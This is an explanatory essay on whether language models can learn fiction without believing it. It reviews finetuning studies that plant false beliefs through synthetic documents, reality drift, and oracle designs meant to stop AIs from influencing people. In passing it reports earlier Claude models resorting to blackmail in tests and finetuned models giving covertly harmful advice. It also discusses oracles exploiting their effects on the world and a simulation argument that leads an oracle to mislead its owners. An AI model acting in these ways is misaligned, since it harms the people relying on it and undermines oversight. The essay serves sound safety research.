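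False statements in a prompt can have a larger effect on what a model says about everything else. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 invented statements. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a children's cartoon. Others used names the researchers had made up, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

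After reading about made-up cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about real cities. After reading about cities from fiction, it stopped accepting between 17% and 27% of them. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since a model has probably seen Bikini Bottom in its training text and can recognise it as fiction. But answering "neither true nor false" also counted as no longer accepting a statement, so some models may have reasonably guessed from the list that the questions were about an imaginary world, without losing their beliefs about real cities.

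Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which fewer than 8% of the true statements changed status in any subject area. For this version, they refitted the probes with invented statements labelled true, and the models never read the list before the statements being tested. The result shows that models represent real and invented facts differently enough for a probe to separate them, but it leaves open whether a model's beliefs change along with its answers when it reads about Norminsk. Any such change need not outlast the conversation, unlike reality drift, a side effect of finetuning in which a model begins to treat unrelated invented things as real.

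## Can a language model learn a fiction without coming to believe it?

Training on invented material changes a model's weights, unlike putting a list of invented cities in a prompt, so any confusion the training causes can last. Yet developers have long trained language models on large amounts of fiction, and the models can usually distinguish it from fact. Qwen3-14B, for example, gives Harry Potter about a 1% chance of being real. But finetuning on documents that have nothing to do with him can raise that figure to 55%. Finetuning on a false story can also make a model believe it, even if every document comes with a warning that it is false.

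### Novels in the training text

The first GPT model learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels (Roland and So, *Generative AI & Fictionality*, 2026). Google's BERT soon followed, learning from the same novels and English Wikipedia. Roland and So also cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

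A novel rarely includes a statement that its characters don't exist, so models probably learn this from text about the novel, such as reviews, interviews with the author and encyclopedia entries.

Fiction can also change how a model behaves without giving it any false belief. Earlier versions of Anthropic's model Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Euronews (2026) reported that the company traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic also found that training on stories about AIs behaving admirably made its models behave better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text with different portrayals of AI. The portrayals affected how the models behaved, and adding examples of good AI behavior helped much more than removing examples of bad behavior.

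The characters don't have to be AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, a model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories whose characters showed a dislike of such tasks through body language. Each training example began with a user asking for a story, so the text was openly fiction. The model could pick up a character's dislike of spreadsheets without believing that the character existed, as human readers sometimes pick up the manners of people in novels.

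### Warnings that finetuning ignores

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied whether models come to believe the facts in a story. They finetuned models on synthetic documents containing fabricated claims, including that the pop singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents about Sheeran included Reddit threads arguing about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. In one version, the researchers surrounded the documents with strongly worded warnings that the whole scenario was imaginary.

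Before finetuning, the model expressed belief in the fabricated claims 2.5% of the time on average. After finetuning on the documents with warnings, it did so 88.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the same documents without warnings. The warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Models have no trouble following such a warning when they read a similar document in a prompt, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure.

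Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Penman measured how often the finetuned model gave a coherent answer that treated the story as false. It did so 22% of the time for Sheeran's gold medal, with or without the warnings. For a story about an invented dentist in Portland, the rate was 0% with the warnings and 30% without them, though the 30% figure is very uncertain. The average with warnings across four sets of documents was about 9%. Since the warnings described the material as imaginary, this is also evidence that labelling documents as fiction does little to stop a model from believing them.

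Slocum and colleagues had already noticed the problem in their work on belief depth. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version of the notice attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", and a longer one listed exactly which parts were untrue. All three notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity, but had almost no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

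The effect extends to behaviour. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also finetuned a model on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden. The model adopted the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the labels.

### Why a warning can fail

Finetuning adjusts a model to better predict the next token of each document. Most of the tokens in a Reddit thread about Sheeran's training facility depend on what the story claims, and very few depend on whether it is true. A model that has stored "Sheeran won the race" will predict the thread well, and storing "Sheeran won the race, but only in a made-up story" instead would not improve its predictions. The two versions would lead to different answers when someone asks who won the race, but the training documents never include that question outside the story.

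This explains why the warning does little to steer training towards the second model, but not why training nearly always produces the first. According to Mayne and colleagues, finetuning is biased towards representing claims as true. They found that a model could reach a state consistent with the warnings, but that this state was unstable and further finetuning moved the model out of it. Penman suggests that the warning may be too short compared with the document.

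Models also have difficulty with negation before any chatbot training. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models on statements that a city is not in some country. Two answered "False" almost every time. Probes fitted to the negated statements could still separate the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, so the models did contain the information. But a probe fitted to simple statements got the negated ones the wrong way round, apparently because it measured whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". Later finetuning corrected the models' answers. If a model also represents "Sheeran" and "gold medal" as belonging together whenever it reads about the claim, denying the claim could strengthen that association.

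Gilbert's interrupted readers also tended to remember false sentences as true, but they saw each sentence once and were distracted from its label. The models received the warning with thousands of documents, without interruption.

### Labels that work

Training can teach a model to take account of a label if the label helps predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings. A definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, while a separate example asked what xyz did and gave the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

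In a second round of finetuning, the model received only new definitions, including equal numbers under each of these two tags. When it later answered questions, it relied more on definitions with the first tag than on those with the second, although nothing in the second round rewarded this. The difference was small, and the model still partly absorbed definitions under the second tag. The effect was first noticeable in a model with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

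Labels can also make ordinary pre-training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average performance of ordinary pre-training while using 33% less data. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. The experiment did not test whether the addresses affected which sources the model believed.

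Naming a well-known novelist as a document's author may not be enough to mark it as fiction for a language model. In one experimenter's informal test, this seemed to reduce the model's belief more than a plain denial did. But the test covered a single claim, and the experimenter later attributed most of the difference to phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

Slocum and colleagues had much clearer success with pretence. They finetuned a model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction that set out the story, described it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the story. A similar instruction at the top of documents was less effective, and only the conversations prevented belief in every category of claim. The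 researchers suggest that training changed the part of the model that handles role-play without changing its ordinary answers.

Another possible explanation is that the instruction already contained the story, so the model could work out what to say in each conversation without storing anything new. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longest warnings on the documents also summarised the story, and models still came to believe the plausible stories. One way to test this explanation would be to ask the finetuned model to pretend again without telling it the story. If it could still supply the details, it would have learned the fiction and kept it separate from its beliefs.

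Penman's models learned both the details of a story and that it was fictional. Penman used two methods, both relying on a copy of the model that had been told the story was fictional. One, *in-context distillation*, finetuned the model on the documents and also trained it to match the copy's answers to questions about them. Afterwards, the model treated the Sheeran story as false in 95% of answers and the dentist story as false in 100%. However, this method needs a new set of questions and answers for each story.

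The other method, which Penman calls Goggles, avoids this. For each document, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight so that the model predicts the document better. Goggles are small networks that alter the gradient before it reaches the weights. Penman trained them on about 40,000 documents covering 4,000 subjects, so that a model finetuned through them on unlabelled text would answer like the copy that knew the text was fiction. Penman then applied them to stories they had not been trained on:

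| Finetuned on | With warnings | Through Goggles, without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 94% |
| Invented dentist | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented things | 12% | 94% |

The percentages are the share of answers that treated the story as false. The aim was for a model to be able to report, for example, that a polymer called Crysolene-7 is fictional and that its supposed strength is 48 gigapascals. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Penman tested the method on only one model, which has eight billion weights. The method stopped working when the finetuning made smaller changes at each step than the Goggles had been trained on.

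### How Harry Potter became real

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to believe one invented story may also lead it to believe unrelated ones, an unwanted side effect they call reality drift. They finetuned Qwen3-14B on documents about an invented AI called PRISM-4, made by an invented company, Nexus Research. The documents gave PRISM-4 an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Finetuning raised the model's score for Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%, and its score for the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, from 3% to 53%.

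To calculate these scores, the researchers asked questions such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

They adjusted each probability for the number of tokens in the ending, then averaged the score over seven phrasings and several sets of instructions. Reality drift is the decrease in the gap between the average score for real things and the average for fictional or made-up ones.

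A score of 55% does not mean that the model would call Harry Potter real 55% of the time. If it gave "real" a probability of 2%, "fictional" 2% and everything else 96%, the score would be 50%. For four of the seven phrasings, the two endings together typically had a probability below 5%. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the model write its own answers and had another model judge whether each one treated the thing as real, leaving out the unclear ones. The averages for Qwen3-14B were as follows:

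| | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, from probabilities | 6.5% | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| Famous fiction, from written answers | 0.9% | 30.3% | 8.1% |
| Made-up names, from probabilities | 5.7% | 60.1% | 22.8% |
| Made-up names, from written answers | 1.4% | 58.2% | 10.5% |

The drift for famous fiction is much smaller in written answers but doesn't disappear. For names the researchers invented, such as Orrenhaus Labs, the two measures nearly agree after ordinary finetuning. Believing in Orrenhaus Labs is also the more understandable mistake, because a model that has just read thousands of documents about an unfamiliar company might reasonably conclude that unfamiliar companies tend to exist. It has no similar reason to conclude that Harry Potter is real.

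The last column shows a method that Nutter and colleagues call *grafting*. Researchers usually finetune a model that has already been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot. With grafting, they finetune the base model instead, record how its weights change, and add the same changes to the chatbot:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{chatbot}} + \Delta_{\text{base}}$$

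Here *θ* stands for a full set of weights and Δ for the changes learned from the documents. The grafted model believed in PRISM-4 and its maker as strongly as the model finetuned in the ordinary way, but it scored 25% for Harry Potter, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. Across two families of models, grafting avoided 68% to 78% of the drift on made-up names. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, the grafted model showed the intended trait much less.

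Another way to reduce drift is to begin every training document with the same short tag. The researchers exclude the tag from the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to write it but can learn to associate the documents' contents with it. In Nutter and colleagues' test, the tag cut the average score for famous fiction from 51.7% to 25.7%, and for made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%. But the model also displayed the intended trait less strongly, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag in their main experiments, and their models still came to believe the false claims. So a tag can limit how far the effects of finetuning spread without preventing the model from believing the documents.

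Nutter and colleagues also trained a model in the order developers would use, with the PRISM-4 documents first and chatbot training afterwards. This model gave PRISM-4 and its maker an average score of about 94%, but its score for made-up names was only 5 points higher than that of a model that had never read the documents. So believing one fiction need not make a model believe others. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the usual method causes drift by interfering with what the model learned in post-training.

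Finetuning changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Truth probes separated real from made-up things by 30 points before finetuning and by 9.7 points afterwards. Most of the change came from real things, whose average score fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The model seems to have blurred the distinction between the two more than it came to represent made-up things as real.

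*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports similar blurring in small Llama models. In one with eight billion weights, the gap between the probe scores of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after finetuning on false stories, but did not shrink after finetuning on ordinary conversations. The post attributes the drop specifically to false facts, but finetuning on mathematics problems, which were not false, also reduced the gap to 0.75. Some of the drop may therefore come from finetuning on material unlike a chatbot's usual conversations, whether or not that material is true.

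### Nowhere to store a fiction, or no reason to use it?

These results allow two interpretations. Language models might have no equivalent of the "possible world box" that Nichols and Stich proposed for children's pretence, so they come to believe whatever they learn. Or they might be able to store a claim as true only in a story, and finetuning might bypass this ability.

Models know a lot about Harry Potter without believing he is real, which would be hard to explain if they could not store anything as fiction. Penman's results also count against the first interpretation. Both of his methods produced ordinary changes to a model's weights, and the finetuned models kept the content of a story while treating it as fictional, without a label in the prompt.

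But models may not need a separate box to do this. They could store "Harry Potter went to Hogwarts" and "Harry Potter is a character in a novel" in the same way as any other facts, and combine them when they answer. A model would then have to learn both the content of each fiction and its status as fiction. The Sheeran documents gave the model thousands of chances to learn the content, but few of their words depended on the status. On this view, in-context distillation worked because it trained the model on answers that depended on the status.

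A general ability to set fiction apart should also work for new stories, without separate training on each one. There is some evidence that it does. Krasheninnikov's model applied what it had learned about the tags to new definitions, and Penman's Goggles worked on new subjects. However, the first effect was small, and the second required an extra network to alter the training process. The evidence therefore favours the view that finetuning bypasses an ability models already have, but that ability may be little more than remembering which things are fictional.

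## How do you ask such a system about the real world?

The uncommitted system has a model of one harbour and no belief about whether that harbour exists. A more general version would model many possible worlds, including some where Dover has four tides a day and some where nobody built the town, and would treat them all as hypothetical. It could not usefully answer a question about Dover until somebody told it which world the question was about. The obvious way to specify the world is to ask about the actual one, but whether that helps depends on what "actual" means.

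### "Actual" and "here"

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, asks us to imagine being the God described by the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz. This God knows infinitely many possible worlds in complete detail and has made one of them actual. Adams asks what that world has that the others lack. It is hard to see how the difference could be one more item in the world's description, which was already complete. Kant's hundred thalers raised the same difficulty.

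David Lewis thought that the actual world has no special status among possible worlds. In *Anselm and actuality* (1970), he proposed that "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the context in which it is used. "Here" refers to the speaker's place, "present" to the speaker's time, and "actual" to the speaker's world. People in another possible world would be right to call their own world actual, just as people in Calais are right to call Calais "here". Lewis also held that other worlds are as real as ours, which few philosophers accept. Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, agrees that our concept of actuality is indexical, but holds that the property it picks out may be one that some things have and others simply lack.

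Bricker keeps the indexical concept because it explains how we know that we are actual. If "actual" only named a special property, a merely possible person would have all your reasons for thinking that he had it. If the word works like "here", you can't be wrong to call yourself actual. Bricker then asks whether this knowledge is as trivial as knowing that I am here. It is trivial when the aim is to question a machine. If a lost walker phones mountain rescue and says "I'm here", what she says is true but doesn't help them find her. Adding "in the actual world" to a question is just as unhelpful if the system can't identify which of its worlds contains the questioner. The questioner has to describe something about that world, as the walker has to describe what she can see.

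Even a complete description of the right world can leave out one's own position in it. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who live in the same world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world, including what the god on each mountain throws, but neither knows which god he is. A god could find out by looking at what was in his hand, but he would then learn something that, as Lewis argued, his complete knowledge of the world had left open. Lewis therefore took the content of a belief to be a set of possible positions rather than a set of worlds, with each position consisting of a world and a particular individual at a particular time.

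The unlocated system has the same problem as the gods. It can list every high tide of the century but cannot identify the next one. A questioner can solve this by including her time and place in the question. For example, the system can answer "When is the first high tide at Dover after 9 a.m. on 5 December 2026?" without a clock.

### A flood record

Records can tell the system which world she means. Suppose it considers two candidates. In World A the quay at Dover is low enough for the highest tides to cover it, and in World B it is not. The system gives each a probability of 0.5. The questioner has a harbour record that reports a flood on the quay, and such a record has a probability of 0.9 in World A and 0.1 in World B, where only a freak storm could cause one. By Bayes' rule,

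$$P(A \mid \text{record}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If she asks whether the highest tides can cover the quay, the system gives yes a probability of 0.9. A second, independent record with the same probabilities would raise this to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99.

The system never has to believe that either world exists. Suppose we give each world a starting weight of 0.05 and put the remaining 0.9 on there being no world, and so no records. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the record gives 0.045 for World A, 0.005 for World B and zero for no world, so World A still gets nine-tenths of the total. The system can do this without believing that the record exists. Like the juror in Frege's example, it may judge only that if this record exists, the quay is probably low. The questioner knows that the record exists because she is holding it, so she can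 conclude that the quay in her own harbour is probably low.

The link to reality therefore comes from her. If she enters a flood from a novel as a harbour record, the system does the same arithmetic and again gets 0.9 for World A. That is a sound answer about the novel, where the quay probably is low, but it could easily be false of the real Dover. She could instead enter the fact that a novelist wrote about a flood there, which is true of her world but weak evidence about the quay. If the probability that a novelist would write such a scene is 0.3 in both worlds, each world stays at 0.5.

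A true record can still mislead the system if its list of candidate explanations is too short. If a burst reservoir caused the flood and the system never considered reservoirs, it will be too confident that the quay is low. A system that suspected that its records came from a simulation would also need candidates for that possibility.

Several researchers have designed question-answering systems that lack some ordinary belief or separate one kind of claim from another. The designs differ in what the system would believe about the world and itself, and those beliefs affect which questions it can answer accurately.

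### A world model without a "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed an oracle that would model the world in detail without representing any part of the world as itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was running there, but it could not conclude "that project is me". It would know less about its own position than Lewis's gods, who at least know that they are gods on mountains.

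People would question it by setting a condition. To look for a cancer treatment, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then try that treatment in the real world. As with the flood record, the questioner supplies part of a world and the system fills in the rest. But nobody knows yet whether the condition is true, so the treatment will work only if the system's model of biology is right. Byrnes also saw that the scenario might leave out something important, such as the cure starting a plague, so he would ask follow-up questions about side effects.

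Commenters doubted that anyone could build such a system reliably. One pointed out that a predictor is often more accurate if it models its own effect on the world, so training for accuracy might produce unintended self-knowledge. The same commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes had given Solomonoff induction as a clear example of a self-unaware system, because its world model would never include the statement that it was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. He later corrected himself, noting that the hypercomputer selects a predictive algorithm and that it isn't obvious whether this algorithm would be self-unaware. He also withdrew his claim that any system is self-unaware if it runs a deterministic computation on its inputs and prints the result.

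Another commenter thought Byrnes was excluding the wrong thing. On this view, a system is an agent because it chooses its outputs by their predicted consequences. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" would not make a system choose that way, and a system that already did would be an agent even without the sentence.

The design becomes less accurate when the oracle is part of the scenario it is modeling. Once newspapers had reported its cancer cure, it would model the famous oracle in Mexico from the outside, and only roughly, because it cannot fully simulate itself. If asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that scientists in Mexico will get one from their oracle. Byrnes would therefore ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles. This avoids the problem, but the answer then describes a different world from the questioner's.

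### An oracle with a false belief about itself

SilentCal (2018), in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, proposes making the oracle falsely certain that none of its actions can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It would still write correct answers, because its goal would be to write them, whether or not they had any effect.

This certainty leads to further mistakes. Suppose the oracle needs the result of a long calculation and accidentally sets other computers to work on it. When they send back the result, the oracle cannot conclude that it caused this. SilentCal expects it to decide that the world contains another AI just like it, and that the other AI set the computers to work. It would also think that this other AI was wrong to consider itself powerless. The oracle would then have a nearly correct account of what its own hardware was doing, but would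 attribute those actions to the other AI.

The oracle's false belief might harm its forecasts less than we would expect. SilentCal thought that the oracle and its imagined twin would both settle on whichever forecast was most accurate after including the forecast's own effects, so the false belief would not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. The oracle would make errors when asked about causes. For example, if fish prices at Dover rose because traders had read its forecast, it could not give that forecast as the reason.

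One commenter thought it risky to build a flawed understanding of the world into an AI. SilentCal was more concerned that the flaw might correct itself. For instance, the oracle could create a helper program that tried things at random and repeated whatever worked. This would exploit the oracle's effects on the world without any belief about them.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

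Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, also wanted to stop an oracle from using its answers to influence people, but their design requires no false beliefs. Normally the operators switch their counterfactual oracle off without any reward, and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let *F* be the quantity in question and *o* the oracle's answer, and let *I* be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

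$$R = -I\,(F - o)^2,$$

which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

The oracle may know that people will probably read its answers. It reasons on the assumption that they won't because only its unread answers affect its reward, much as Cohen's defence lawyer reasons in court on the assumption that her client is innocent.

For tide times this costs no accuracy, because the water does not respond to forecasts. Profits do respond, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies made profits ranging from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers did see it, a company made 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. A company that would have made 6, and for which the oracle correctly predicted 6 in the unread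 case, therefore made

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. More training would not have helped, because the network was correctly predicting what the company would make if no one read the forecast. A forecast *q* that allowed for its own effect would have to satisfy *q* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*q*, which gives 10.5. If the oracle published 10.5, the company would make exactly that, but only because of the forecast. SilentCal's oracle would presumably output 10.5, while Armstrong and O'Rourke's outputs 6.

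Their design also restricts what people can ask, because the automatic system has to be able to check answers that nobody has read. The question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If the answer does stay hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might expect people to read the second one's answer, and would then forecast a world influenced by that answer.

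### Conditioning on what a camera shows

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a predictor that models the world to predict what certain cameras will show. They think large language models may be predictors of this kind. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write text, which developers then collect and filter. When someone types a prompt, the model treats it as text the camera has recorded, infers what sort of world would have produced it, and predicts what comes next.

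This is the same calculation as in the flood example, but with far more candidate worlds. The model can also infer past events from later ones. If people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on the model's other information. Suppose the model is given the fact that Evan Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he was going home to his family if it had little information about him, but if it had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that an earthquake was a possible reason.

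A questioner can condition this predictor only on observations. She cannot tell it that a vault contains a diamond, only that a camera shows one there, and a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. Web addresses and other labels attached to a text give the predictor better evidence of where the text came from, but people can fake those too.

The answers have the same limitation because a predictor asked about Dover forecasts what a text about Dover would contain, including any mistake that writers about the harbour usually repeat. The predictor may have worked out the truth while making its forecast, but Hubinger and colleagues deliberately ask what people can do with such a model without access to its internal understanding.

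The model must also estimate when the text was collected. Like Lewis's gods, it might know all about a world without knowing its own place in it. Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model trained only on text from the past could predict later times well.

### Separating facts from claims

The Scientist AI programme aims to give answers about the harbour itself rather than about what people write about it. It belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The programme's latest paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a Predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05.

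Before training, a process called *contextualization* would sort the data into two kinds of statement. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results would appear in a form reserved for facts. Everything else would become a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is false, although it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. A flood in a novel would presumably become a record of what the novelist wrote, which is the weak but true record in the Dover example.

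Whether the sea really flooded the quay would then be a *latent variable*, something not given in the data that the Predictor has to estimate. Whenever a record contains a claim, training would require the Predictor to consider the truth of that claim as a possible explanation for the record. A real flood might explain both a chronicle entry and a builder's bill for repairs, which would otherwise need separate explanations. Users would ask their questions in the factual form to get the probability that the flood happened, rather than the probability that somebody mentions one.

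Labels alone might not achieve this, since the models that Mayne and colleagues finetuned came to believe false stories despite prominent warnings. The Scientist AI design would also require the Predictor to give separate probabilities to a claim and to the event of someone making it. But Bengio and colleagues list two assumptions that still need testing. One is that facts about the world will usually be central to the best explanations of what people say. The other is that the factual form will keep its intended meaning in subjects where the data are almost all claims.

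This design would give the system more explicit beliefs about the external world than the other designs would, in the form of probabilities for statements about it. Training would aim those probabilities at the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the system's starting assumptions and data and may be wrong. The theory also assumes that the mechanisms that govern future events were already at work in the past.

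Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation, the Predictor would rarely be unjustifiably confident, such as by giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior was below 90%. The share of questions with this error would shrink towards zero, though the Predictor could still make it on an unusual question. A surrounding program could also withhold a prediction if releasing it seemed too dangerous.

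For forecasts that influence their own outcome, Bengio and colleagues want the released answer *q* to remain correct after its release:

$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{released answer} = q)\bigr)$$

Here *Q* is the Predictor's probability for the statement *y* given the background *x*, and "do" means someone sets the answer to *q* and lets the consequences follow. The same reasoning gave 10.5 for the company's profit. A question can have several such answers. For example, if depositors empty a bank whenever it is forecast to fail, a high forecast and a low one may both come true. A question can also have no such answer. Every forecast of the chance of a crowd at the quay is wrong if people stay away when the forecast is above 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and otherwise turn up, which raises it to 90%.

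When several answers are consistent, the surrounding program cannot choose between them by accuracy, so it would use explicit rules. When no answer is consistent, the program could release the one that comes closest. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to "what if you said *q*?" is still an open problem.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026). In the meantime, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether existing language models already have a kind of consistency that the Scientist AI would get from training. Suppose that a harbour clerk is careful with a probability of 0.7, and that a flood he reports really happened with a probability of 0.9 if he is careful and 0.5 if he is careless. The probability of the flood must then be

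$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78.$$

Potash gave seven models sets of records like these and asked for each of these probabilities separately, so a model could not see its other answers. He then compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

When the records were simple and stated every number, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent. Over all the questions about hidden facts, the direct answers of the two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were within two percentage points of the implied ones on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. DeepSeek had them even on some questions where the records stated every number. Haiku and Gemini did worst on claims with several linked parts, where the records described the sources' reliability only in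 words such as "usually". Haiku's average gap on these was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%.

In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a questioner can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer, so she can use it to decide which answers to distrust.

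## What goes wrong when a system takes the real world to be unreal?

The uncommitted system prints 11:42 without any view on whether Dover exists, and this doesn't make it less accurate. A system that believes its surroundings are simulated may also print 11:42. But if it expects the simulation to differ from the real world, it will give answers that fit the simulation.

Suppose someone asks such a system how likely a plan is to succeed. The right answer is 95% in an unsimulated world and 20% in the simulation that the system thinks it is in. If *s* is the system's confidence that it is simulated, it will report

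$$s\,q_{\text{sim}} + (1-s)\,q_{\text{real}} = 0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 27.5\%$$

when it is 90% sure. A questioner in the unsimulated world gets a figure that is 67.5 percentage points too low, although the system made no mistake in its arithmetic and was right about each world taken separately.

The error equals *s*, the probability the system assigns to being simulated, times the difference between its answers for the simulation and for the real world. The error is zero if the system thinks the two worlds match on the point in question. For example, if it gives a claim a 95% probability in both, it reports 95%, even if it is certain that it is simulated. Similarly, a system that doesn't believe in the real world still gives the right tide times if it expects its simulated sea to rise and fall like a real one.

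More evidence may not correct the error, because a simulation could match everything the system has observed and still differ from the real world on the point in question.

### The oracle and the war

The forum post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* describes how an honest oracle could reason its way into such an error. It simplifies an older argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction. In the story, humanity is disputing territory with a neighbouring alien civilisation and has an oracle that always tries to predict what people will observe. People ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

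By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would approve. But the oracle also considers that it might be in a simulation. Simulating an oracle and its inputs, with nothing else around them, takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one facing such a decision. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably simulated.

The oracle then considers why anyone would run the simulation. One motive would be to influence real civilisations that rely on oracles. Simulators who wanted such civilisations to surrender could show each simulated oracle a President who is unhappy after a war and happy after a surrender. A real oracle that couldn't rule out being simulated would predict the same results, and its owners would act on the prediction. The oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than humanity's,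 infers that the simulators probably favour the aliens, and predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

We can keep the figures for war, 95% in the unsimulated world and 20% in the simulation, and suppose that the figures for surrender are 40% and 90%. An oracle that is 90% sure it is simulated then reports 27.5% for war and 85% for surrender, which reverses the correct order. The order reverses whenever the oracle is more than 44% sure it is simulated.

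According to the post, the oracle isn't being stupid, because most oracles in its position might really be simulated. One problem is that the oracle and the people have different evidence. A farmer on the border could argue that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence oracles. This is a good reason for him to think he is real, but the oracle has received only one sentence from him and can suppose that the rest of him doesn't exist.

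The writer thinks a bigger problem is that people asked for a probability when they should have cared about the stakes. Suppose the decision matters a thousand times more in an unsimulated world, where the future of whole planets depends on it. If we weight each case by its importance as well as its probability, we get

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1000 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 1 \times 20\%}{0.1 \times 1000 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 94.3\%.$$

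The writer applies this reasoning to their own life. They think they are probably in a simulation, but they mostly bet and make decisions as if they were not.

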